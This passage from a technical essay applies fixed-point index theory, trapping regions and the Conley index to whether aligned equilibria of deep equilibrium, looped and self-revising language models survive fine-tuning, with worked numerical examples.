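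The bad thermostat has a larger boundary margin than the good one. It moves the temperatures at the ends of the range, 18 and 22, by 6 degrees, while the good one moves them by 1. The persistence theorem therefore guarantees that the useless equilibrium survives changes six times as large. The margin is large because the bad thermostat moves the boundary temperatures past the equilibrium and out the other side of the range.

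### Unstable directions that cancel

The map that doubles every vector in the plane has Df = diag(2, 2) and moves every state except the origin farther from the origin. Here I − Df = diag(−1, −1). Each unstable direction contributes a factor of −1 to the determinant, so the determinant and the index are both +1.

The determinant of I − Df is the product of 1 − λ over the eigenvalues λ of Df. A real eigenvalue is the factor by which Df scales vectors along a particular line, and complex eigenvalues come in pairs where Df rotates as well as scales. Each real eigenvalue above 1 contributes a negative factor to the product, while real eigenvalues below 1 and complex pairs contribute positive ones. The index of a regular fixed point is therefore +1 if the number of real eigenvalues above 1 is even, and −1 if it is odd.

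Stability requires much more, namely that every eigenvalue has absolute value below 1. An eigenvalue of −2 or a complex pair of absolute value 2 makes a fixed point unstable without affecting the index. In a state space of a thousand dimensions, a fixed point with 500 unstable directions can have index +1. The index doesn't establish stability in continuous-time systems either. *Topological Necessary Conditions for Control Dynamics* (2022) gives a formula for the index of a typical equilibrium in such systems that depends only on whether the number of stable directions is even or odd.

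### Period doubling

A system can also stop settling at an equilibrium that neither moves nor changes its index. Replace the 5 in the cubic example with an adjustable strength k:

f(x) = x − k(x − 0.2)(x − 0.5)(x − 0.8).

The fixed points are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for every positive k, and the slope at the aligned state 0.2 is 1 − 0.18k. At k = 5 the slope is 0.1 and nearby states converge quickly. As k grows, the slope becomes negative and the state overshoots 0.2 at each step. These overshoots shrink from step to step while k is below about 11.1. Above that, the slope is below −1 and small overshoots grow. With k = 12.4, a state that starts at 0.21 goes to 0.189, 0.215, 0.184 and 0.223, and eventually alternates between about 0.164 and 0.260. If the aligned region is the set of states below 0.25, every second state is then misaligned.

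This bifurcation is called period doubling. The index at 0.2 stays +1 throughout, because it can change only when the slope passes +1. The margin of the interval from 0.1 to 0.327 rises from 0.052 to 0.129.

We can detect the change on a line by computing the index of the map applied twice. This two-step map has slope (−1.232)² ≈ 1.52 at 0.2, so its index there has fallen from +1 to −1. The two states of the cycle are new fixed points of the two-step map, each with index +1, so the total is still +1. This test can fail in the plane. For example, two steps of the doubling map multiply every vector by 4, and the index is again +1.

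### Stability constrains the index

Stability does imply an index of +1, because when every eigenvalue has absolute value below 1, each real eigenvalue gives a positive factor in the determinant and each complex-conjugate pair gives two factors whose product is positive.

This extends to fixed points that are not regular. A set is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it and converge to it. *Infinite Series in Cohomology* (Hernández-Corbato, Ruiz del Portal and Sánchez-Gabites, 2018) proves that if such a set is connected and meets a mild condition on its shape, its index under an iterated map equals its Lefschetz number, which is computed from how the map acts on the set's connected pieces and holes. A single point has Lefschetz number 1, so an isolated fixed point with index −1, 0 or 2 is never asymptotically stable. The index alone therefore shows that the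 middle state of the cubic example is not asymptotically stable.

McLennan turns this implication into a rule for economics, the index +1 principle. Its hypothesis is that people will not keep returning to an isolated equilibrium unless it is stable under some natural process of adjustment. Its theorem is that any isolated equilibrium stable under such a process has index +1. In a game, a process is natural if no player ever shifts strategy in a direction that lowers their expected payoff, and if the process comes to rest exactly at the Nash equilibria.

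Economists rarely know how people adjust, but the principle doesn't require that knowledge. Any blend of two natural processes is also natural, so no new resting points appear as one process deforms into the other, and the index is the same for every natural process. As evidence for the hypothesis, McLennan reviews laboratory experiments. In one, seven groups of eleven people played coordination games for 22 rounds, and all seven groups converged to an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. McLennan presents the principle as a guide to what to expect and allows for exceptions.

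### Components and the Euler characteristic

The theorem for games comes from Demichelis and Ritzberger's *From evolutionary to strategic stability*, a 2000 discussion paper published as a journal article in 2003. The theorem covers whole connected components of equilibria and uses the Euler characteristic, an integer that depends on a set's shape. One computes it by dividing the set into points, edges, faces and higher-dimensional cells, then counting points minus edges plus faces, and so on with alternating signs. A point has Euler characteristic 1, and so does a line segment, with two endpoints and one edge (2 − 1 = 1). A triangle's outline, which is topologically a circle, has 3 − 3 = 0. The surface of a tetrahedron, which is topologically a sphere, has 4 − 6 + 4 = 2.

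Demichelis and Ritzberger prove that if a component of Nash equilibria is asymptotically stable under a natural process, its index equals its Euler characteristic. McLennan sketches one of their proofs:

1. Near a stable component there is a function that decreases along every trajectory and is zero only on the component. The states where it is at most some small ε form a region that trajectories enter but never leave.
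2. Following the process for a short time defines a map on this region, and the index of that map is the index of the component.
3. Following it for a long time carries the whole region close to the component. A further deformation then moves every state onto the component and leaves the component's own states where they are.
4. No fixed point reaches the region's boundary along the way, so the index stays the same. The final map has the same index as the map that leaves every state of the component unchanged, and that index is the Euler characteristic.

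The condition can rule out stability for equilibria that are robust in other respects. Kohlberg and Mertens constructed a two-player game whose equilibria form a single closed loop. The loop's index is +1, so the game still has an equilibrium near the loop after any sufficiently small change in payoffs. But the loop's Euler characteristic is 0, not +1, so no natural process makes it asymptotically stable.

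The converse of the theorem fails, because an equilibrium can have index +1 and still be unstable. Suppose two players each choose one of three options and receive a dollar if they match. The three equilibria in which both always choose the same option have index +1. The three in which both toss a coin between the same two options have index −1. The indices of all seven equilibria must add up to +1, so the remaining one, in which both choose among all three options at random, has index +1. McLennan points out that this equilibrium is evidently unstable. If one player begins to favor an option, the other does better by favoring it too.

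In another of McLennan's examples, due to Balkenborg and Vermeulen, stability and guaranteed survival come apart completely. Three players each choose A or B. All of them receive 1 unless all three choose the same letter, in which case all receive 0. There are two components of equilibria:

- One player chooses A, another chooses B, and the third does anything. These equilibria form six line segments joined into a hexagon, and all pay 1. The hexagon is asymptotically stable, so its index is its Euler characteristic, 0.
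- All three toss coins, for an expected payoff of 0.75. This equilibrium has index +1, but if players shift toward the better option in proportion to the gain, it has two unstable directions.

The persistence theorem guarantees that the coin-tossing equilibrium survives, but players leave that equilibrium and end up at the hexagon, which the theorem doesn't cover. A small change to the process can remove every resting point near the hexagon. The players would still stay close to it and earn nearly 1, though they would never come to rest, so good behavior can persist without an equilibrium nearby.

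### Survival outside the aligned region

Let k = 5 again, and let fine-tuning shift the cubic map upward by 0.04. This is less than the margin of 0.052 for the interval from 0.1 to 0.327, so an equilibrium survives there, but it is now at about 0.263, outside the aligned region below 0.25. It is also stable, with a slope of about 0.61, so a system that was resting at 0.2 moves to 0.24, 0.251 and 0.256, and stays misaligned.

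The chosen region was wrong because it extends beyond the aligned one. A shift of 0.04 exceeds the largest margin available inside the aligned region, which is 0.034.

A smaller shift can cause a different failure. At a shift of 0.03, the lowest equilibrium is at 0.242 and is still aligned and stable. But the middle equilibrium, which separates the states that end up low from those that end up high, has moved from 0.5 to 0.429. A system that starts at 0.45 now climbs to 0.829 instead of descending to 0.2. The index of a region around the aligned equilibrium does not depend on where the middle equilibrium lies, as long as it stays outside the region.

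### Trapping regions

We need a condition on the trajectories themselves to guarantee where they go. A trapping region is a closed and bounded set T that the map sends into the interior of T. A trajectory that starts in T never leaves, so if T lies inside the aligned region, every later state is aligned.

The cubic map sends the interval from 0.1 to 0.327 into the interval from about 0.199 to 0.275. This leaves a gap of 0.052 at the top and 0.099 at the bottom, so the original interval remains a trapping region if the map shifts up by less than 0.052 or down by less than 0.099. McGehee (1988) proves the general version in *Some Metric Properties of Attractors with Applications to Computer Simulations*. Let T be a trapping region for a map f, and let β be the shortest distance from the image of T to the outside of T. Then T is also a trapping region for every continuous map that differs from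 f by less than β.

This condition is harder to meet than the one in the persistence theorem, because it restricts the change throughout T and not just on its boundary. A map that agrees with f on the boundary but throws one interior state out of T keeps the index and destroys the trap. The two tolerances can also differ for the same region:

| Region | Image under f | Boundary margin | Trapping tolerance β |
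|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.327 | 0.199 to 0.275 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | 0.199 to 0.240 | 0.034 | 0.010 |
| 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.199 to 0.216 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

In the second row, the map sends the state 0.1 to 0.24, so a small upward shift pushes the result past 0.25. Leaving out the states below 0.15 restores the full tolerance, but the guarantee then covers fewer starting states.

McGehee calls the largest β among an attractor's trapping regions the attractor's intensity. The attractor at 0.2 has an intensity of 0.052. McGehee proves that the intensity is also the threshold for errors that differ from step to step. If every error is smaller than the intensity, a trajectory that starts on the attractor stays within the attractor's basin, well away from the edge. This result matters for systems with some randomness at each step, which the persistence theorem does not cover.

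*Intensity* (Meyer and McGehee, 2020) extends the idea to systems that change continuously in time. It compares two population models with the same equilibria and the same slopes there. In one model, the population recovers faster from intermediate sizes, and its attractor tolerates larger disturbances. So neither the slope at an equilibrium nor the width of its basin is enough to determine how much disturbance the equilibrium can withstand.

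Behavior inside T can still change. *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001), a set of lecture notes, includes a lemma showing that under a small change an attracting set cannot disappear or become much larger, but it can shrink abruptly. For the map 2x² − x³, the interval from 0 to 1 is an attracting set, and a system can rest at 1. Multiplying the map by any factor slightly below 1 leaves 0 as the only attracting state in the trapping region, so a system resting at 1 drifts to 0. The system then loses its alignment if only the upper half of the interval counts as aligned, but keeps it if the whole interval does.

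A trapping region also does not have to contain an equilibrium. Brouwer's theorem guarantees one if T is a ball or another convex shape, but if T is a ring, the system may circulate forever.

### The Conley index

Trapping regions apply only to sets that attract from every side. The Conley index, which Charles Conley developed in the 1970s, also covers saddles, repelling sets and cycles, and distinguishes among them. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) gives the construction for continuous time. The construction starts with a closed and bounded region N. Any trajectory that stays in N for all time, past and future, must never touch N's boundary. Other trajectories leave N through a part of it called the exit set, L. Collapsing L to a single point gives a new shape, and the Conley index records that shape's connected pieces and holes in each dimension.

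An equilibrium that attracts from all sides has no exit set, and its index is nonzero only in dimension 0. A typical equilibrium with u unstable directions has an index that is nonzero only in dimension u, so the Conley index gives the number of unstable directions, where the fixed-point index gives only its parity. Barge and Sanjurjo (2023), in *Shape Index, Brouwer Degree and Poincaré-Hopf Theorem*, state how the two are related. The Euler characteristic of the Conley index equals the degree of the motion on N, up to a sign that depends on the dimension of the space. With the sign convention for fixed points, the values are:

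| Set inside N | Conley index nonzero in | Fixed-point index |
|---|---|---|
| Attracting equilibrium | dimension 0 | +1 |
| Saddle with one unstable direction | dimension 1 | −1 |
| Repelling equilibrium in the plane | dimension 2 | +1 |
| Attracting cycle | dimensions 0 and 1 | 0 |

For iterated maps, the Conley index also includes how the map acts in each dimension, which explains the overreacting thermostat. On a line, slopes of 2 and −2 both give an index in dimension 1, but the negative slope also flips the line, which changes the fixed-point index from −1 to +1.

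A nonzero Conley index means that some trajectory remains in N forever. If the part in dimension 0 is nonzero, some connected piece of N has no exit, so it contains an attractor. The index stays the same under continuous changes as long as no permanently trapped trajectory touches the boundary of N. This condition is stricter than the one for fixed points because it also applies to cycles and all other lasting behavior.

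The Conley index can also show that some starting states never reach an attractor. Milionis and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the attractor's index differs from that of the whole state space. They apply this to the Kohlberg–Mertens game, whose loop of equilibria has a hole while its space of strategies has none. So under any continuous process without randomness or memory, some starting states never reach the loop, even if it is an attractor. A similar argument for approximate equilibria applies to a set of games with positive volume.

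Like the fixed-point index, the Conley index describes N as a whole. In the period-doubling example, the map sends the interval from 0.12 to 0.43 strictly inside itself for every k from 5 to 12.4. The interval's Conley index therefore stays the same over this range, even though the system stops settling at 0.2 and starts alternating.

### Structural stability

A stronger requirement is that everything about the dynamics survives except exact positions. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently similar system has the same pattern of trajectories after a continuous relabeling of the states. Similarity usually means closeness in both values and derivatives. Equilibria, cycles and basins in the original system then have counterparts in the similar one, with the same stability.

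The assumption is strong, and the conclusion doesn't specify how large a change the system can withstand. McGehee observes that a structurally stable system may have a neighbor within 10⁻¹⁰⁰ that behaves differently, while a computer's rounding errors are around 2⁻⁶⁴. A proof of structural stability would therefore not even show that a computer simulates the system correctly, let alone that its behavior survives fine-tuning. Relabeling also ignores location, since it can match an equilibrium at 0.2 with one at 0.263.

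### Comparing the tools

A change of prompt changes the map, just as fine-tuning does, so a margin of known size can cover both. If f is the map for one prompt before fine-tuning and g is the map for another prompt afterwards, the theorems apply whenever the total difference between f and g is smaller than this margin. In the house example, the freezing night alone changes the map by 4 degrees, which exceeds the margin of 1 degree.

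| Tool | Does an equilibrium still exist? | Is it aligned? | Does the system reach it? | Does this hold for every prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonzero fixed-point index on U | Yes, if the change on the boundary is below the margin | At least one is, if U lies in the aligned region | Unknown | For prompts whose maps stay within the margin |
| Index compared with Euler characteristic | Only if the index is nonzero | Unknown | A mismatch rules out stability; a match proves nothing | Needs a separate comparison for each map |
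| Trapping region T | Yes if T is convex; otherwise an attracting set does | All later states are, if T lies in the aligned region | It stays in T if it starts there, but may not come to rest | For prompts whose maps stay within β |
| Conley index of N | Some lasting behavior does, if the index is nonzero | That behavior is, if N lies in the aligned region | Can prove that N contains an attractor, or that some starting states miss it | While no lasting trajectory touches the boundary of N |
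| Structural stability | Yes, for changes of unknown size | Not guaranteed, since positions can move | Basins survive, but their edges can move | No usable bound |

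## Deep equilibrium models and looped language models

The index applies most directly to networks that compute their output by finding a fixed point of a map. The map is explicit, its states are lists of numbers, and fine-tuning changes it by changing its parameters. But most of the theory about these networks assumes stronger conditions than a nonzero index, because engineers also need the fixed point to be unique and easy to find.

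### Computing with an equilibrium

In a deep equilibrium model, a single layer f, or a small block of layers, takes both the input x and an internal state z. The network reads its output from a state z* that satisfies

z* = f(z*, x).

Applying f to z* again changes nothing, so z* is what an infinitely deep stack of identical layers would produce if it settled.

In the smallest example, the state z is a single number. Let f(z, x) = tanh(wz + x), where w is a weight and tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. With w = 0.5 and x = 0.3, applying f repeatedly moves the state from 0 to 0.291, 0.418, 0.469 and 0.489, and it settles at 0.501.

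Real models usually replace this plain iteration with a faster solver. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) uses Anderson acceleration, which combines the last few states and their errors to make a better next guess. In its 140-million-parameter language model, the solver stops when ‖f(z, x) − z‖ falls below 0.03% of the length of z, or after 64 steps.

Training requires knowing how z* responds to a change in the parameters θ. One could trace the change back through every solver step, but the computer would have to store all of them. The implicit function theorem avoids this. A change in θ alters f directly, and also indirectly by moving z*, so differentiating both sides of the equation gives

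dz*/dθ = J · dz*/dθ + ∂f/∂θ,

where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f with respect to z at z*. Solving for the unknown gives

dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ.

This formula uses only the final state, so its memory use does not grow with the number of solver steps. The inverse exists exactly when det(I − J) is not zero, so the formula works at regular fixed points. The index of a regular fixed point is the sign of the same determinant.

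Many models replace the inverse with the identity matrix to save time. In a language model with 60 million parameters, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad found that the exact gradient used 4.8 times as much memory and took 2.7 times as long per step. It improved perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, only from 34.05 to 33.91.

### Conditions for a single equilibrium

The equation z* = f(z*, x) may have no solution, or several. With w = 2 and x = 0, the one-number example has equilibria at −0.958, 0 and 0.958, with indices +1, −1 and +1. Sittoni and Tudisco (2024), in *Subhomogeneous Deep Equilibrium Models*, point out that the same trained weights and input can then lead to different states, which makes results hard to reproduce. Several known restrictions on the layer prevent this.

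The simplest is to make f a contraction. Since the slope of tanh never exceeds 1, any w between −1 and 1 will do.

Monotone operator networks, which Ezra Winston and Zico Kolter introduced in 2020, allow a wider range of weights. In one dimension, the idea is to make z − f(z, x) increase with z, so that it equals zero only once. This holds for every w below 1, even w = −5. With that weight and x = 0, plain iteration bounces between values near 1 and −1, but a solver that moves only a fifth of the way toward f(z) at each step converges. In *Positive Concave Deep Equilibrium Models* (2024), Gabor, Piotrowski and Cavalcante object that enforcing this restriction on a full network's weights takes complex numerical techniques.

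Gabor and colleagues use layers with nonnegative weights, states and inputs, and a concave activation function (one whose graph bends downward). A concave curve that starts above the diagonal at zero and eventually flattens out crosses the diagonal only once. With w = 2 and x = 0.1, the slope at zero is almost 2, so the layer is not a contraction, but it has only one nonnegative equilibrium. They prove that plain iteration converges to this equilibrium from any nonnegative starting state, with errors that shrink geometrically.

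Sittoni and Tudisco instead limit how the output responds to rescaling. Roughly, if all the numbers in z grow by 1%, no number in f(z) may change by more than μ%. If μ is below 1 and f is positive, there is exactly one positive equilibrium, and applying f repeatedly converges to it. The proof measures the distance between two states by the ratios of their entries. Applying f shrinks this distance by the factor μ, so Banach's theorem applies. Some layers meet the condition for any weights. For example, tanh(Wz) + 1.5 has a μ of about 0.57 for every weight matrix W.

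Ding, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Sides of The Same Coin*, state a result that is topological. Take a closed and bounded region U and a state z₀ inside it, and consider the equations

z = λf(z) + (1 − λ)z₀

for all λ from 0 to 1. If none of them has a solution on the boundary of U, then f has a fixed point in U. This is the argument behind the persistence theorem, starting from the constant map z₀, whose index is +1. The condition means that f never leaves a boundary state in place or pushes it directly away from z₀. Ding and colleagues credit the theorem to earlier work on solving equations by homotopy, in which one deforms an easy problem into a hard one and follows the solution. The deformation therefore runs from an artificial map to a trained layer, whereas an argument about fine-tuning needs one from a trained layer to a fine-tuned one.

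| Route | Weights allowed in the one-number example | Equilibria | Plain iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction | −1 < w < 1 | Exactly one | Converges from any start |
| Monotone operator | w < 1 | Exactly one | May fail, though other solvers converge |
| Positive concave | w ≥ 0, with x > 0 and z ≥ 0 | Exactly one | Converges from any nonnegative start |
| Subhomogeneous | Any w, if the layer adds 1.5 to tanh(wz) | Exactly one positive | Converges from any positive start |
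| Homotopy | Any w, if no solution reaches the boundary of U | At least one in U | May fail |

If the architecture enforces the condition for all weights, the layer has exactly one equilibrium after every fine-tuning run, and there is no margin to check. This holds even for runs that train the model to help with crimes, so the existence of an equilibrium is not evidence that the model is aligned. If the layer meets the condition only for some weights, fine-tuning can make the layer violate it. For example, raising w from 0.9 to 1.1 at x = 0 increases the number of equilibria from one to three.

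### How far the equilibrium of a contraction can move

Contraction gives more than existence, because it limits how far the equilibrium moves. Let f be a contraction with factor L and fixed point z*. Suppose that fine-tuning replaces f with g, that the two differ by at most ε at every state, and that g has a fixed point z′. Then

‖z′ − z*‖ = ‖g(z′) − f(z*)‖ ≤ ‖g(z′) − f(z′)‖ + ‖f(z′) − f(z*)‖ ≤ ε + L‖z′ − z*‖.

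Moving the last term to the left and dividing by 1 − L gives

‖z′ − z*‖ ≤ ε / (1 − L).

If L = 0.9 and f changes by at most 0.01, the equilibrium moves by at most 0.1. For the same change in f, the bound is 0.02 when L = 0.5 and 1 when L = 0.99.

If g is also a contraction, Banach's theorem guarantees that the new equilibrium exists and that iteration converges to it. The proof doesn't use the index, and its conclusion is stronger than the persistence theorem's. For a ball of radius 0.1 around z*, the boundary margin is at least (1 − L) × 0.1 = 0.01, so the persistence theorem tolerates a change of nearly the same size. It guarantees at least one equilibrium in the ball, but doesn't rule out others elsewhere or show that the system reaches any of them.

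The bound is useful even if g is not a contraction. After each application of g, the state's distance from z* is at most L times its previous distance, plus ε. Wherever it starts, every trajectory therefore ends up within ε/(1 − L) of z*, or arbitrarily close to that range. The new system might never converge, but it eventually stays near the old equilibrium. If all states within 0.11 of z* are aligned, the system's eventual states are aligned too.

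The same reasoning applies to solvers that stop early. If the solver returns a state z with ‖f(z) − z‖ = r, then z is within r/(1 − L) of the true equilibrium.

We can also express the bound in terms of parameters. For a layer tanh(Wz + x) with n numbers in its state, changing W by ΔW changes f by at most ‖ΔW‖√n at any state the layer can produce, where ‖ΔW‖ is the largest factor by which ΔW stretches a vector. With n = 1,000 and L = 0.9, keeping the equilibrium within 0.1 requires ‖ΔW‖ of at most about 0.0003. The bound therefore gives a guarantee, but only for fine-tuning runs that change W very little.

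### Degree theory applied to networks

Mathematicians have used the degree mainly to count a network's equilibria. *Fixed points of competitive threshold-linear networks* (Curto, Geneson and Morrison, 2018) studies simple models of brain circuits. Each neuron's activity moves toward its external input plus the weighted activity of the others, or toward zero if that sum is negative. In a competitive network, where neurons can only inhibit one another, the indices of all equilibria add up to +1 except at exceptional parameter values, so the number of equilibria is odd. Since stable equilibria have index +1, a network of n neurons has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ stable equilibria.

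Fine-tuning can change a network's behavior without changing its total index. For example, if two neurons each receive an external input of 1 and inhibit each other with weight −2, the network has three equilibria. Two are stable, with one neuron active at level 1 and the other silent. In the third, which has index −1, both are active at level 1/3. If retraining weakens the weights to −0.5, the only equilibrium has both neurons active at 2/3. The total index is +1 before and after, but the network can no longer settle into a state where only one neuron is active, which may have been its purpose.

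*Complexity and dynamics of partially symmetric random neural networks* proves that a large random network has only one equilibrium when its effective gain, a measure of connection strength, is below 1. The proof uses a degree argument that assumes stability, which random matrix theory justifies as the network grows. Just above a gain of 1, the number of equilibria can grow exponentially with network size. For uncorrelated connections and a gain of 1.1, the paper's leading-order formula gives roughly 5,000 expected equilibria in a network of 1,000 neurons, and their indices still add up to +1. Trained weights are not random, so these numbers don't carry over to a real model, but they show how a moderate increase in all the weights can take a network from one equilibrium to thousands.

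Degree theory can also prove that a layer has several equilibria. *Fixed Points of Cone Mapping with the Application to Neural Networks* (Gabor and Rykaczewski, 2022) considers order-preserving maps, for which raising the entries of the state never lowers the entries of the output. If such a map lowers every entry of some state x′, it sends the box of nonnegative states below x′ into itself, so the box has index +1. Gabor and Rykaczewski find a second, separate box with index +1 and show that, under their assumptions, a large ball containing both boxes has index 0. The rest of the ball therefore has index −2 and must contain a third equilibrium.

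One of their examples is the layer σ(10x − 4), where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The layer lowers 0.3 to about 0.27 and raises 0.6 to about 0.88, so it has an equilibrium between them, near 0.33. It has two others, near 0.02 and 0.997. The positive concave condition would allow the weight of 10 and the sigmoid, but not the −4. If fine-tuning changed this layer's bias from zero to −4, the layer would go from one equilibrium to three.

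### Attractor Models

Whether trained language models meet any of these conditions is an empirical question. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad designed their Attractor Models around a fixed point because looped models already seemed to be approximating one. A Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, first proposes a state y₀ for each token. A smaller module T then refines the proposal by solving

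y* = T(y* + y₀),

and the model computes the probabilities of the next token from y*.

With 770 million parameters, the design scored 26.8 on a collection of language benchmarks, against 22.4 for an ordinary Transformer of the same size and 25.5 for one with 1.3 billion parameters trained on twice as much text. A version with 27 million parameters, trained on about 1,000 examples, solved 91.4% of a set of extremely hard Sudoku puzzles. In the 60-million-parameter model, the solver converged for 99.7% of the tokens in a validation set, but for 12.4% when y₀ served only as the starting state and did not enter the later steps.

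To prove that the equilibrium exists and is unique, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad assume that the refinement step maps some ball of states into itself and is a contraction there. They acknowledge that this assumption is local and that an arbitrary trained Transformer block may violate it. In their experiments, they generally find that J shrinks all vectors at the equilibrium. This implies that the step is a contraction in some neighborhood of y*, but it doesn't establish the size of that neighborhood, on which the size of the tolerated change depends.

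They also argue that training keeps the model within the contracting range. The exact gradient contains (I − J)⁻¹, which grows without limit as an eigenvalue of J approaches 1, and they describe this as a barrier that training cannot cross. A real barrier would be valuable, because I − J becomes singular at exactly the point where the index could change. But training moves in finite steps, and a very large gradient can push the parameters across the boundary as easily as away from it. Two of the three main language models also approximate the inverse with the identity, which removes the growing factor. Finally, the barrier would not stop an eigenvalue from passing −1, which makes the equilibrium unstable while I − J stays invertible, as in period doubling.

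They also found that after training, y₀ already lies close to y*, and the models lose little if they skip the solver and decode y₀ directly. The backbone that proposes y₀ therefore accounts for most of the models' performance, and it is an ordinary Transformer that fine-tuning also changes. If T is a contraction with L = 0.9, moving y₀ by 0.01 moves y* by at most 0.09, but no theorem about T limits how far fine-tuning moves y₀.

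### Looped models

Looped models run their block a set number of times instead of solving for a fixed point, so it is more surprising that many of them reach one. A block usually contains several layers, and Blayney and colleagues show that each layer then settles at its own state, so the model repeats the same cycle of states on every loop. The index is the same whichever layer is treated as the start of the loop.

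Blayney and colleagues tested 12-layer models with random weights to find out which design choices produce this behavior. The most important was input injection, which feeds a representation of the prompt into the block on every loop. No configuration was stable without it. Most configurations that used it were stable, except those that arranged their normalization layers as Ouro does, the trained model that kept drifting.

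A simplified equation explains part of this. In some looped models, one loop changes the state h to

Ah + Be + R(h, e),

where e represents the prompt, A and B are matrices, and R contains everything nonlinear. If we ignore R, the state converges for every prompt only if the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. Without input injection, A is the identity matrix and its spectral radius is exactly 1. In three ordinary language models that researchers had converted into looped ones, Blayney and colleagues measured values between 0.45 and 0.52.

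They also varied the spectral radius directly by replacing A with a single number in a 140-million-parameter model trained with at most 16 loops. With the number set to 0.25, the model's predictions stayed consistent for up to 128 loops. At 1.0, the state kept growing, and perplexity rose when the model ran more loops than it had in training.

A spectral radius below 1 is a much weaker condition than contraction. It doesn't constrain R, which can expand distances even when A shrinks them, and it doesn't limit how far the equilibrium moves when the map changes. Let A have 0.5 in both diagonal entries, 10 in the upper right and 0 in the lower left. Its spectral radius is 0.5, but adding 0.01 to the second coordinate of the map moves the equilibrium by 0.4 in the first coordinate. A contraction with factor 0.5 would allow a movement of at most 0.02. The standard Parcae model avoids this problem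 in its linear part because its A is diagonal.

Even a few tokens that don't settle are a problem, because the theorems concern the combined state of all the tokens in a prompt, and each token draws on the ones before it. A single token that orbits instead of coming to rest is enough to keep the combined state from reaching a fixed point, even if one exists. Blayney and colleagues note that Jonas Geiping's group, which built the looped model Huginn, had already observed orbiting states.

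None of these results apply to ordinary Transformers, which have no loop, and looping their layers doesn't necessarily create an equilibrium. In the random models with one common arrangement of normalization and no input injection, the state grew without limit. Each loop's contribution became small relative to the state, so successive states pointed in nearly the same direction, which looked like convergence.

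### One prompt at a time

The prompt is part of the map, so each prompt has its own equilibria and its own margin. Suppose that x represents the prompt in the earlier example, tanh(wz + x) with w = 2, and that the model refuses a harmful request if its state is negative and complies if it is positive. At x = 0, the negative equilibrium is at −0.958, and the largest margin for a region that contains it but excludes the other equilibria is 0.266. As x increases, this margin shrinks according to 0.266 − x/2. It reaches zero near x = 0.533, where the negative equilibrium merges with the middle one and vanishes.

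Now let fine-tuning lower w from 2 to 1.9:

| Prompt x | Refusing equilibrium before | Margin | Change in f where the margin is smallest | Refusing equilibrium after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.958 | 0.266 | 0.023 | −0.947 |
| 0.3 | −0.908 | 0.116 | 0.031 | −0.878 |
| 0.5 | −0.802 | 0.016 | 0.036 | None |

For the first two prompts, the change is well within the margin and the equilibrium barely moves. For the third, a model that starts at −1 settled at −0.802 and refused before fine-tuning, but now climbs to 0.983 and complies. Tests at x = 0 and x = 0.3 would not reveal this. No single positive margin works for every prompt with a refusing equilibrium, because the margins get arbitrarily close to zero as x approaches 0.533.

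A single contraction factor L for all prompts would solve this problem, because the bound ε/(1 − L) would then apply to every prompt. An architecture could enforce such a factor, but measuring J on a sample of prompts cannot establish one, because another prompt may have a larger factor. The state also has a separate list of numbers for each token, so a longer prompt gives a map on a larger space. In the 770-million-parameter Attractor Model, the state for a full-length prompt of 2,048 tokens has 1,280 numbers per token, or about 2.6 million in total.

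### From the equilibrium to the answer

Even if the equilibrium survives for every prompt, the model's behavior may change. An Attractor Model multiplies y* by an output matrix to score each possible next token. Suppose the vectors for "Sorry" and "Sure" in this matrix differ by a vector of length 2. If y* moves by at most 0.1, the difference between their scores changes by at most 0.2. A lead of 0.5 for "Sorry" would survive this, but a lead of 0.05 might not, so the most likely first word of the answer can change from a refusal to agreement while the equilibrium stays within its bound.

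Fine-tuning can also change the output matrix or, in many looped models, the layers after the loop. The same equilibrium can then lead to a different answer. A guarantee would have to limit these changes as well as the changes to f, and define the aligned region by the resulting scores.

These scores determine only one token. The model adds that token to the prompt and then solves for the equilibrium of a different map. If fine-tuning changes one word early in the answer, every later equilibrium depends on text the original model would not have written, and a bound that compares the two models on the same prompt no longer applies.

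## Self-refinement loops and conversations between copies of a model

In a revision loop, the map acts on text instead of internal states. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, write the loop as

V(t+1) = R(V(t)),

where V(t) is the draft after t revisions and R is one call to the model with a fixed instruction, such as a request to make the text clearer. Any language model can run such a loop, including an ordinary Transformer.

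### Why the index does not apply to texts

The index stays constant when a map changes continuously, but texts cannot change continuously, because no text lies halfway between "yes" and "no". If R turns a draft into one text before fine-tuning and a different text afterwards, its output has to jump. A continuous deformation therefore cannot change R, so the persistence theorem does not apply to fine-tuning that changes R's outputs.

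Brouwer's theorem does not apply either, because a collection of separate texts is not convex. For example, if a reviser replaces "big" with "large" and "large" with "big", a draft containing either word alternates between two versions forever, so no such draft is a fixed point.

Fine-tuning can easily cause jumps in a model's output. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and under deterministic decoding (temperature 0) it picks the token with the highest score. Suppose the top two tokens are "cannot" at 5.00 and "can" at 4.99. If fine-tuning raises only the score of "can" by 0.02, the model picks "can" instead. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the text may change as well.

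### A margin for a fixed text

There is a simple substitute for the persistence theorem. Let V* be a text that the model returns unchanged at temperature 0. At each position in V*, measure the gap between the winning token's score and the runner-up's, with V* as the input and the earlier tokens of V* already written. Let ε be the largest amount by which fine-tuning changes any score at these positions. Then V* is still a fixed point if

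smallest gap > 2ε.

In the worst case, the winning token's score falls by ε and a rival's rises by ε, which closes the gap by 2ε. If the gap is larger than that, the first token stays the same. The model then chooses the second token in the same context as before, so that token stays the same too, as does every later one up to the end-of-text marker. With a smallest gap of 0.4, for example, V* survives any fine-tuning that changes each of these scores by less than 0.2.

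The smallest gap plays the same role as the boundary margin, but this condition guarantees that the fixed point remains the same text, so an aligned fixed point stays aligned. This is stronger than the index's guarantee that some equilibrium exists in a region. If the condition also holds for every revision between a starting draft and V*, the fine-tuned model makes the same revisions and reaches V*.

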